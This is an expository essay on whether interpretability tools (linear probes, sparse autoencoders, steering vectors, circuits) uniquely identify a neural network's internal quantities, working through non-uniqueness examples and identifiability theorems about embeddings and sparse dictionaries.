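# Whether a good fit identifies what is inside a model: non-uniqueness in interpretability probes

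## What it means for data to identify an internal quantity

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, called weights, that are set during training. Given an input such as a sentence, it computes a list of numbers at each layer in turn until it produces an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network gets from input to output. Much of the current work is called mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computation as well as the outputs. For instance, researchers hope to learn whether a language model's internal numbers carry the information that a request is harmful, at which layer they do, and whether that information affects the reply.

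Anyone who holds a copy of a neural network can read every weight and record every activation (the vector of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input) exactly. But the direction among the activations that stands for "harmful", or the set of components that carries out a task, cannot be recorded directly. Researchers infer such quantities by fitting a simpler model to the recorded numbers. Even when the fit is excellent, it is quite often not the only excellent fit.

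### What researchers fit

The simplest tool is the probe, a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a property of the input or output from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a separate weight and adds up the results. Its output for a given input is called the readout. The distinction between readouts and probe weights matters because data can determine the readouts even when many different sets of weights would produce them.

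A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to approximate each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors and z contains their weights. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. A feature is one dictionary vector together with its weight, and researchers often give it a verbal label after looking at the texts on which its weight is largest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "feature" more broadly, for any structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept, but here the word has the narrow sense.

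A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. To make one for refusal, they commonly take the average activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers. Adding the difference makes refusals more likely. Barez and colleagues caution that other directions may also steer refusal, and that any one of them may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

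A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the rest of the network is removed or replaced. To find one, researchers typically use activation patching, in which they overwrite one component's activations with values from another input and measure how much the output changes.

A researcher can also start with a guess at the algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles, in which some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last step checks that there are four right angles. The researcher then looks for an alignment map, a function that matches the network's activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. To test the map, the researcher takes the value of a variable from a second input, swaps it into the algorithm, swaps the matching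 activations into the network, and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the outputs agree.

Any of these analyses can also be run as a null control on a system known to lack the structure being sought, such as an untrained network with random weights.

### Two activations that are always equal

Suppose a layer has two activations, h1 and h2, that are equal on every input in the data. A researcher fits a probe w1·h1 + w2·h2 to predict a property y, which is exactly 2·h1 in the data. Since h1 and h2 are equal, the prediction is (w1 + w2)·h1, and the fit is perfect whenever the weights sum to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (50, −48) all fit perfectly.

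For the activation vector h = (1, 0), a probe with weights (2, 0) predicts 2, one with weights (0, 2) predicts 0, and one with weights (1, 1) predicts 1. The data don't favour any of these predictions over the others. Such vectors can arise in practice, for example when a researcher sets h2 to zero to see what it does.

As long as h1 and h2 stay equal, no number of extra samples would determine the two unknowns, because each sample repeats the same equation. A single labelled sample in which h1 and h2 differ would be enough, because it supplies a second equation.

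In practice, fitting software still returns one pair of weights. Many probes penalize large weights, commonly through the sum of their squares. If the weights are 1 + t and 1 − t, their squares sum to 2 + 2t², which is smallest at t = 0, so even a slight penalty selects (1, 1). A penalty on absolute values doesn't select a single pair, because every pair between (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the same total. If a researcher reports (1, 1) as the place where the network stores y, that result reflects the penalty's selection among pairs that fit the data equally well.

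### Estimands, equivalence classes and identifiability

In statistics, the estimand is the quantity a study aims to measure. The equivalence class is the set of all values or explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart, which in the example is the line of pairs with w1 + w2 = 2. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence fixes it uniquely under stated assumptions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a test for this: the estimand must take the same value everywhere inside an equivalence class, and different values in different classes. The sum w1 + w2 passes because it equals 2 all along the line, but w1 alone fails because it varies along the line. The same probe's readout therefore passes at h = (1, 1), where it equals w1 + w2, and fails at h = (1, 0), where it equals w1.

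Asking whether a probe is identifiable only makes sense once we specify which number about the probe and which inputs we mean.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Two SAEs with the same dictionary vectors in a different order describe the activations identically, and the usual definition of identifiability for SAEs allows for reordering and rescaling. Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on the purpose. Someone who only runs the probe on inputs like those in the training data can use any pair on the line, but someone who wants to edit h1 cannot. Joshi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between sorting inputs into two groups, which still works after a great deal of remixing among the internal coordinates, and editing a single piece of knowledge, which requires the individual coordinates.

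The same idea carries over from numbers to whole explanations. Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as identifiable when fixed standards of validity leave exactly one algorithm standing. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour by the same strategy of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. (In networks small enough to check every candidate, they found many incompatible ones that passed.)

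*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, puts all this in one formula. An interpretability task consists of a distribution μ over questions about the network, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q).

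The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest risk, up to changes declared harmless. Probe error fits the formula, with linear probes as the explanations and labelled inputs as the questions. So does IIA, which equals 1 − L when the questions are swaps of internal values and each wrong answer has a loss of 1. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations and dropping questions can only enlarge it, so dropping questions cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable.

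### When the data could settle it but barely do

Exact equality is rare in real activations. Near-equality is common, and it behaves differently.

Let h1 have mean zero and variance 1, and let h2 equal h1 plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Let y = 2·h1 plus noise of variance 1, and take n = 100 samples. The true weights are now (2, 0), and unlimited data would reveal them. For an ordinary least-squares fit, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the noise variance of y, divided by n, times the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations:

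```
covariance of (h1, h2):      |  1.00    1.00 |
                             |  1.00    1.01 |

determinant:                 1.00 × 1.01 − 1.00 × 1.00  =  0.01

inverse:                     |  101    −100  |
                             | −100     100  |

times 1/100:                 |  1.01   −1.00 |
                             | −1.00    1.00 |
```

The diagonal holds the variances of the two weights, so the standard errors of w1 and w2 are √1.01 and √1.00, both about 1.0. The variance of the sum is 1.01 + 1.00 − 2 × 1.00 = 0.01, so its standard error is 0.1. The errors in the two weights almost cancel in the sum, because when the estimate of w1 is too high, the estimate of w2 is too low by nearly the same amount.

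The reason is that the two activations differ only by the small noise in h2, which has a hundredth of the variance of h1. Reducing each weight's standard error to 0.1 takes 10,000 samples. If h1 and h2 were uncorrelated with unit variance, the original 100 would be enough. With 100 samples of the correlated activations, the standard error of the probe's prediction is 0.1 at h = (1, 1), which resembles ordinary inputs, and 1.0 at h = (1, 0), the input that would show which activation matters.

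The penalty is more misleading here than in the exact case. Adding 5 times the sum of squared weights to the squared error gives average fitted weights of about (1.06, 0.88), with a standard error of only 0.1 on each. A researcher who repeated the experiment with fresh samples would see stable weights every time, unlike with the unpenalised fit, even though w1 would be more than nine standard errors from its true value.

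Biologists who fit equations to cells have long had names for these two situations. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) calls a parameter structurally non-identifiable when other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, so that the model's output stays the same. The weights in the exact example are structurally non-identifiable, and no amount of data of the same kind will determine them. Practical non-identifiability comes from measurements that carry too little information, and more measurements resolve it. The paper calls a parameter practically non-identifiable only when its confidence interval is infinitely long. By that standard, w1 in the noisy example is identifiable, because its interval of about ±2 is finite, though not much use. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) uses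 a looser sense that is more helpful here, in which a parameter can be structurally identifiable and still be estimated unreliably because the data are limited or noisy or the experiment was badly designed.

Wieland and colleagues recommend a check called the profile likelihood, which involves holding one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the error. In the exact example, the plot for w1 is a flat line at zero. In the noisy one, moving w1 one unit from its best value raises the squared error by about 1, far short of the 3.84 needed to exclude the new value from a 95% interval. Moving the sum by one unit raises the error by 100. They also warn that the inverse-covariance calculation above, which gives accurate intervals for linear regression, can return a finite interval for a parameter that the data do not determine when the model is non-linear.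 They add that a strong prior assumption, which is what a penalty on weights amounts to, stabilizes the computation but hides the problem, so it needs to be justified by real knowledge of the system.

### Four ways an inference can go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of problems that critics of interpretability often group together as "fragility". The two activations can illustrate each of them.

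The noisy example with 100 samples illustrates estimation error. A right answer exists and the method estimates it, but inaccurately. Variation between random seeds or datasets is also estimation error, as are false positives from running many tests without correcting for their number. Standard statistical methods can address all of these.

Sometimes the class of models is wrong. Suppose y were h1² and h1 followed a bell curve around zero. The best linear probe would then ignore both activations and always predict the average of y, and more data would not change this. This failure is at least visible in the size of the remaining error, if the researcher reports it.

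When h1 = h2, several incompatible fits are all good. The remaining error is zero, and the usual signs of trouble are missing. The paper understandably regards this as the deepest of the four kinds of failure, since a researcher who looks only at the quality of the fit cannot notice it.

Finally, a study can measure one quantity and make a claim about another. Suppose the data fix w1 + w2 at 2 ± 0.1, and the researcher concludes that the network uses y at this layer. The probe has shown only that y is decodable, meaning a simple model can recover it from the activations, and the layers above may not use those activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same gap in brain research. Researchers can recover the category of a seen object from scans of large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts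 predict how the person will categorise it.

This last mistake may be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and sorted the claims and methods by three levels of causal evidence: what occurs together, what changes under an intervention, and what would have happened to the same input under a different intervention. About half of the claims could be read as requiring a higher level of evidence than the method provided. They attribute this largely to unsettled vocabulary, since researchers use verbs like "encodes" for both weak and strong claims. The figure therefore counts possible overstatements and doesn't show that half the findings are false. Their running example is refusal. If activations at some layer predict refusals, then refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they have an effect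 on refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result is enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism.

### Many predictors or many mechanisms

Incompatible good fits have two sources, and it matters which one is at work.

The two-activation probe is underspecified because many predictors fit the same data. The network may well use h1 and h2 in one definite way, but the recorded data don't show which. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this problem mainly affects predictive methods, such as probes and SAEs, and the main remedy is to narrow the class of admissible explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe may be. This is reasonable, but the result is only as trustworthy as the reason for believing the restriction. The penalty that picked (1, 1) also narrowed the class, and its answer was wrong.

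Overdetermination is a fact about the network. The network contains several mechanisms, each of which would be sufficient for the behaviour without the others. In the paper's minimal case, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. We can test a candidate circuit by forcing every unit outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuits with only A, only B, and both units all pass. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0.

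Preferring simpler circuits doesn't fix the test. The smallest circuits that pass are A alone and B alone, and because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them. Preferring simpler circuits also rules out the circuit with both units, which is the one that matches the network.

A different experiment sets A to 1 while the input is 0, and the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B does not depend on A and predicts 0, so this result rules it out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. These interventions give a component the value it would have had on the other input. IIA uses the same kind of swap, which is why it can separate candidates that removal tests cannot. However, a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out an equally high IIA for a rival.

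Removing units one at a time misleads in the opposite direction here. If only A is removed, the output stays the same because B carries it, and the same happens in reverse, so a researcher could conclude that neither matters. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that avoided this mistake. Before a planned movement, both halves of a region in the motor cortex show preparatory activity. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted and then quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Silencing both halves was necessary to show that they were partly redundant. Something similar happens in language models. After researchers disable some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

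Non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy systems. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families, checking every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Yet studies that rely on patching seldom state their assumptions about identification. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) names two such assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that would otherwise stay dormant.

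The remedy for overdetermination in a network is to run more interventions on it, chosen to distinguish the candidates. The right intervention was obvious in the example with A and B because the wiring was known in advance. Nobody knows beforehand which interventions will work in a large network, where a backup pathway may become active only on certain inputs.

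## Proofs about representations: what a model's outputs determine

A researcher who knew a network's exact output on every possible input would still not know everything about its internals. For some kinds of network, proofs establish exactly which internal quantities must be the same in every network with the same outputs and which can differ.

### Many weights for one function

The ReLU function returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. In a layer of hidden ReLU units with a single input x, each unit adds a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer, where w is the unit's input weight, b is its bias, a constant, and a is its output weight. Swapping two units along with their weights and biases only reorders the terms of a sum, so the function stays the same. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

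Rescaling adds infinitely many more possibilities. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so we can multiply w and b by c, divide a by c, and get the same function. For example, if w = 2, b = −1 and a = 3, choosing c = 10 changes them to 20, −10 and 0.3. At x = 2 the unit's activation rises from 3 to 30, but the unit still adds 9 to the next layer. Reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling fails for some, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives sigmoid and tanh as examples.

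Both changes meet the strictest definition in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) because they preserve the output on all possible inputs. The trade-off between w1 and w2 in the previous section doesn't meet it, since it relied on data in which h1 and h2 were equal.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes while the function stays the same belongs to the particular weights, not to the learned function. A ranking of units by activation size can change in this way, but the product a·w is 6 both before and after the rescaling.

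### A change of coordinates in the last layer

Language models have another freedom of this kind in their last step, where the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The embedding f(x) is the last layer's activation vector for the text x, and the unembedding g(y) is a vector of weights for the token y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′).

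The dot product f(x)·g(y) is called the logit. Choose any invertible matrix A, multiply every embedding by A, and multiply every unembedding by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. Then

(A f)·(A⁻ᵀ g) = fᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g = f·g.

Every logit is the same as before, and so is every probability.

Let A be diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. A probe's weights change as an unembedding does, so the first weight is divided by 10.

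| | Original model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of text 1 | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Embedding of text 2 | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 99/101 ≈ 0.98 |
| Probe weights | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Readout for text 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Readout for text 2 | 0 | 0 |

The embeddings of the two texts go from perpendicular to almost parallel, and the probe direction turns from 45 to 84 degrees above the first axis, but the readouts stay the same. Steering vectors transform differently from probes because we add them to embeddings, so we must multiply them by A. A steering vector of (1, 1) points in the same direction as the original probe. After the change it is (10, 1), and its cosine with the new probe is only 0.20, but adding it still raises the readout by 2. The outputs therefore don't determine the cosine between a probe and a steering vector, even though the steering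 vector changes the readout by the same amount in both models.

The readouts stay the same because we transformed the probe to match. A researcher who refits the probe with a penalty on squared weights will generally get different readouts, because the first weight is now a tenth of its old size and the penalty on it is a hundredth as large.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, made such changes in trained networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same and no logit moved by more than about 0.000015, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but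 a ratio of 0.72 means that roughly two of the ten were replaced. In a small image classifier, the cosines changed by only 0.05, but the ratio was again 0.72.

The same problem came up earlier with embeddings in general. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) found that the cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even when their dot products are unique. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective is at fault, since embeddings can't be rescaled if training holds each one to length 1. That is correct, but it only helps with models trained that way. Another option is to whiten the activations, which means choosing coordinates in which they are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. If two sets of activations are linearly related, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their cosines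 agree. However, these cosines depend on which texts the researcher used to compute the variances, and Cain treats whitening as one choice of coordinates among many.

### What equal outputs guarantee

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result about models of the form above under a fairly mild condition. If two such models have embeddings with the same number of dimensions M and give equal probabilities everywhere, then one model's embeddings are an invertible linear map of the other's. The embeddings therefore can't differ by a nonlinear change, such as bending the embedding space.

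The proof is short. For any text and any two tokens a and b, the ratio of the tokens' probabilities is the same in both models. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

With M pairs of tokens we get M such equations. We can write them together as Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), where the columns of the square matrices L and L′ are the differences between unembeddings. If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x), and the matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ is the same for every text x.

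The diversity condition requires that M suitable pairs exist. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, which a language model easily has. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-2 as an example, an early language model with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Having enough tokens isn't sufficient on its own, because the differences must also point in M independent directions.

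A later version of the condition also requires the embeddings to span the whole space. A last layer made up of the two always-equal activations from the previous section would not meet this requirement, and the outputs would determine only the sum of each token's two weights.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. They separate the part of the embedding that contributes to differences between logits from the part that doesn't. Suppose every token's unembedding has 0 as its second coordinate. Then the second coordinate of the embedding could encode whether the text is in French in one model and the length of the text in another, and this would not make their probabilities differ. They prove that two models have equal outputs exactly when an invertible linear map connects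 the parts that contribute, so those parts must have the same number of dimensions. Equal outputs do not guarantee any relation between the remaining parts, even if a probe performs well on them.

### Properties that hold in all of the models or none

Marconato and colleagues then work out which regularities found in one model must appear in every model with the same outputs. Their main case is a question added to the end of a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer, the embedding of the text with the question added is a fixed linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. When this holds for the directions that separate "yes" from "no", a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can recover the relative probabilities the model would give those answers if asked.

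The theorem is that this property holds either in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them. It requires both the directions in which the answer appears and the directions of the original embedding that the answer depends on to lie within the part of the space that contributes to the logits. The diversity condition guarantees this. The theorem holds because models with equal outputs differ by a linear map within that part of the space, and a linear relation stays linear after a linear map. The probe in this theorem predicts the model's own answer, which may be wrong about the text.

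Another well-known regularity is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that contributes to the logits, this is true exactly when

log[p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β · log[p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for every text x, with one non-zero number β. We could in principle check this from the outputs alone. Angles vary between equivalent models but parallelism within this part does not.

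In published plots, though, parallelism often appears in the whole space, where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the outputs narrows which models people end up with, perhaps the number of dimensions or the training algorithm. They also caution against assuming that two well-trained models have equal outputs. A model of this form gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can't exactly match real text, in which some sequences never occur.

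### Probes that don't depend on the choice of coordinates

If outputs fix the embeddings only up to a linear map, it would be odd for a probing method to succeed on one model and fail on an equivalent one. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) therefore require that for every probe in the family a researcher chooses from, the family also contains one that gives the same readouts after any given invertible linear map and constant shift of the coordinates. (The shift arises in models whose last layer has biases, which can absorb it.) They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. Some limit is necessary because alignment maps of unrestricted complexity can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

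The only useful families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to a given degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and pairwise products of activations.

A change of coordinates can take a probe outside a family that limits the number of terms. For example, the probe h1·h2 has one term, but rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that h1 = (u + v)/√2 and h2 = (u − v)/√2, turns it into (u² − v²)/2, which has two. Lee and Kondor tested this on synthetic data with 64 dimensions and 20 random changes of coordinates. When they used algebra to convert a full degree-2 probe to the new coordinates, its readouts matched the originals to within about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the 50 terms that had worked best in the original coordinates did far worse than always predicting the average.

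This counts against sparse probes in the last layer, but the argument depends on which changes of coordinates leave the outputs unchanged. In a hidden ReLU layer, the reorderings and rescalings described earlier turn a probe on three units into another probe on three units, so they don't undermine a preference for probes that use few units. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries. A result from the right family of probes can still be uninformative, since even random features can allow a linear readout.

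### When outputs are close but not equal

Two separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. Whether the guarantees survive small differences depends on how we measure them.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so tokens that are unlikely under the first model hardly affect it. If the first model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the second gives it one in a billion, that token contributes less than 0.00001 to the divergence, even though the log-probabilities differ by 6.9.

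Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. In their construction, each embedding lies close to the unembedding of its most likely token, and the second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. Lengthening the unembeddings gives the most likely token nearly all the probability in both models, so the divergence shrinks while the embeddings don't change. In their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 when two sets of embeddings are linear maps of each other and near 0 when they are linearly unrelated.

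They suggest that the same could happen in language models, because often only a few next tokens are plausible. Their evidence from trained networks is weaker. They retrained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings and found trucks between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings was 0.55. The two networks had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that models with similar loss can have different embeddings, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly equal outputs.

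Lee and Kondor prove a guarantee for models whose logits are compared directly. If the average squared difference between two models' logits is at most ε², then some linear map fits the first model's embeddings to the second's with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest factor by which the second model's unembedding matrix stretches any direction. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. With σ = 0.01 it could be as large as 10, because the embeddings can differ a lot along a direction that hardly affects the logits.

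Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, extend this kind of guarantee to probes. If a linear probe can read a concept exactly in one model, another can read it approximately in the other model, with an error bounded by a multiple of the squared logit distance. They also bound logit distance using KL divergence, but this bound is too weak to use. If every token has probability at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

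The difference shows up when a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues tested this with pictures of birds labelled by class and by attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds about as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their embeddings picked the right attribute only slightly more often than the 3% expected from guessing. One of the two logit-based training methods brought probe accuracy within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. But the KL-trained students also had a larger KL divergence from the teacher than the logit-trained ones, so the experiment compares training methods without holding the closeness of the outputs fixed.

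*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that if two language models have similar logits around the same inputs, they also have similar derivatives with respect to those inputs, as long as the derivatives change smoothly.

Some probes carry over even between models from different developers. Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, used unlabelled texts to align its activations with those of Mistral-7B, and tested the probes on Mistral. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The sentiment probe scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral. The probe for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. On a randomly initialised network, the two probes scored 0.51 and 0.52.

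### Earlier layers and true variables

Most of these theorems cover only the last layer, while researchers often probe and steer earlier ones. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove that if training determines the outputs, it also determines an earlier layer's activations up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) and some error. The error bound is proportional to √(2L + L²), where 1 + L limits how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. For L = 0.1, the square root is about 0.46. For a tenfold stretch, like the one in diag(10, 1), L is 9 and the square root is almost 10.

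This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only up to a linear map, because rigid motions preserve distances. If L were small, the cosines between activations would also be nearly determined once we subtracted the average activation. But Nelson and colleagues say the condition is difficult to test in real networks.

They also distinguish two meanings of "identifiable". A representation is statistically identifiable if independent training runs produce the same one, up to simple changes. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the true variables behind the data, which requires further assumptions about how the data arose. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) likewise notes that earlier work on linear identifiability relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables.

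### One fixed network

Someone studying a single network doesn't need to guess which matrix A applies. A cosine of 0.98 between two embeddings is a fact about that network, but its meaning is in doubt because another network with identical outputs could have a cosine of 0 for the same two texts. The cosine alone therefore can't support a claim that the network treats the texts as similar. Lee and Kondor similarly argue that, for probes, working with one fixed network doesn't make its coordinates part of the information it represents.

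A network's actual coordinates still matter for some purposes, such as choosing how strongly to steer it. Adding a steering vector of length 1 along the first axis changes the logits ten times as much in the original model as in the version transformed by diag(10, 1).

Getting the same readouts from equivalent models doesn't establish what those readouts mean either. If a researcher trains a probe for "harmful" on prompts in which the harmful requests are always longer, the probe may track length instead, and the matching probe in every equivalent model will return the same numbers.

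## Proofs about sparse features: when a decomposition is unique

The theorems about representations compare models by their outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is fitted only to a network's activations, which aren't labeled with the features that produced them, so many dictionaries might fit equally well. Signal-processing researchers have long studied this problem as dictionary learning, and recent proofs about SAEs build on their results.

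### One activation with two codes

An SAE has to estimate a dictionary D of feature vectors and, for each activation h, a code z of feature strengths such that h ≈ Dz. The dictionary usually has several times as many vectors as h has coordinates, so infinitely many codes reproduce a typical activation exactly. The SAE therefore needs a rule for choosing among them.

One common rule adds a penalty on total strength, λ‖z‖₁, to the training loss. The dictionary vectors must then have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. The other common rule limits the number of active features to k. A TopK SAE computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and it is trained to minimise only the reconstruction error.

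Neither rule guarantees the right code. Take the unit vectors d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (1, 1)/√2, and the activation (2, 1):

```
2·d1 + 1·d2    =  (2, 0) + (0, 1)  =  (2, 1)     total strength 3
1·d1 + √2·d3   =  (1, 0) + (1, 1)  =  (2, 1)     total strength 2.41
```

Both codes are exact and use two features each, so a limit of k = 2 can't distinguish them. The penalty is lower for the second code, whichever one generated the data.

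Subtracting one code from the other gives (1, 1, −√2), which D maps to zero. Any two exact codes for the same activation differ by such a vector. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so the difference has at most 2k. If no 2k vectors in the dictionary are linearly dependent, an activation can't have two such codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical form of this condition, which is that the spark of the dictionary, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, must exceed 2k. Here the spark is 3, so the condition guarantees unique codes only for activations with a single feature. Computing the spark is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for a large dictionary.

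### Consistent and correct

Suppose the network builds every activation from d1 and d2, always with more of d1. An SAE with this dictionary and the penalty will use d1 and d3 instead, so a researcher who repeats the fit will get the same wrong decomposition each time.

Nelson and colleagues would call the fit statistically identifiable, because the runs agree, but not structurally identifiable, because they miss the true features. Runs can agree without being right, but if every run is within a distance ε of the truth, any two runs are within 2ε of each other, after the same harmless reordering. Large disagreements between runs, which are common in ordinary SAEs, therefore show that at least one run is wrong.

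Structural identifiability also assumes that there is a true decomposition to recover. For language models, this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, one per concept.

### A perfect fit with the wrong features

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume this hypothesis and still find solutions with zero reconstruction loss that recover none of the true features. When the SAE has more features than the data does, the equations for zero loss have many solutions.

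A small case shows how this can happen even with equal numbers. Let w1, w2 and w3 be unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, standing for "cat", "dog" and "bird", and let each activation contain exactly one of them. The SAE encodes and decodes with the same vectors. It takes the dot product of each vector with the activation, sets negative results to zero, and sums the vectors weighted by the results. With w1, w2 and w3 as its vectors, it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

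The vectors −√2·w1, −√2·w2 and −√2·w3 can be used instead. For the activation w1, their dot products are −√2, √2/2 and √2/2. The negative one becomes zero, and the other two vectors, scaled by their dot products, add up to −(w2 + w3). This equals w1 because the three original vectors sum to zero. By symmetry, the other two activations are also reconstructed correctly. The learned features are now "not cat", "not dog" and "not bird".

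This is a counterexample to a theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies SAEs of this kind in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never active together. The paper correctly shows that the true features are an optimal solution if no two of them are less than 90 degrees apart. It also states that this solution is unique up to order when the SAE has as many features as the data, but the written proof works through only the case of two perpendicular features. The paper's loss has no sparsity penalty. Adding one would remove the counterexample, because the "not" features need two active unit vectors, each of strength 1, where the true features need one.

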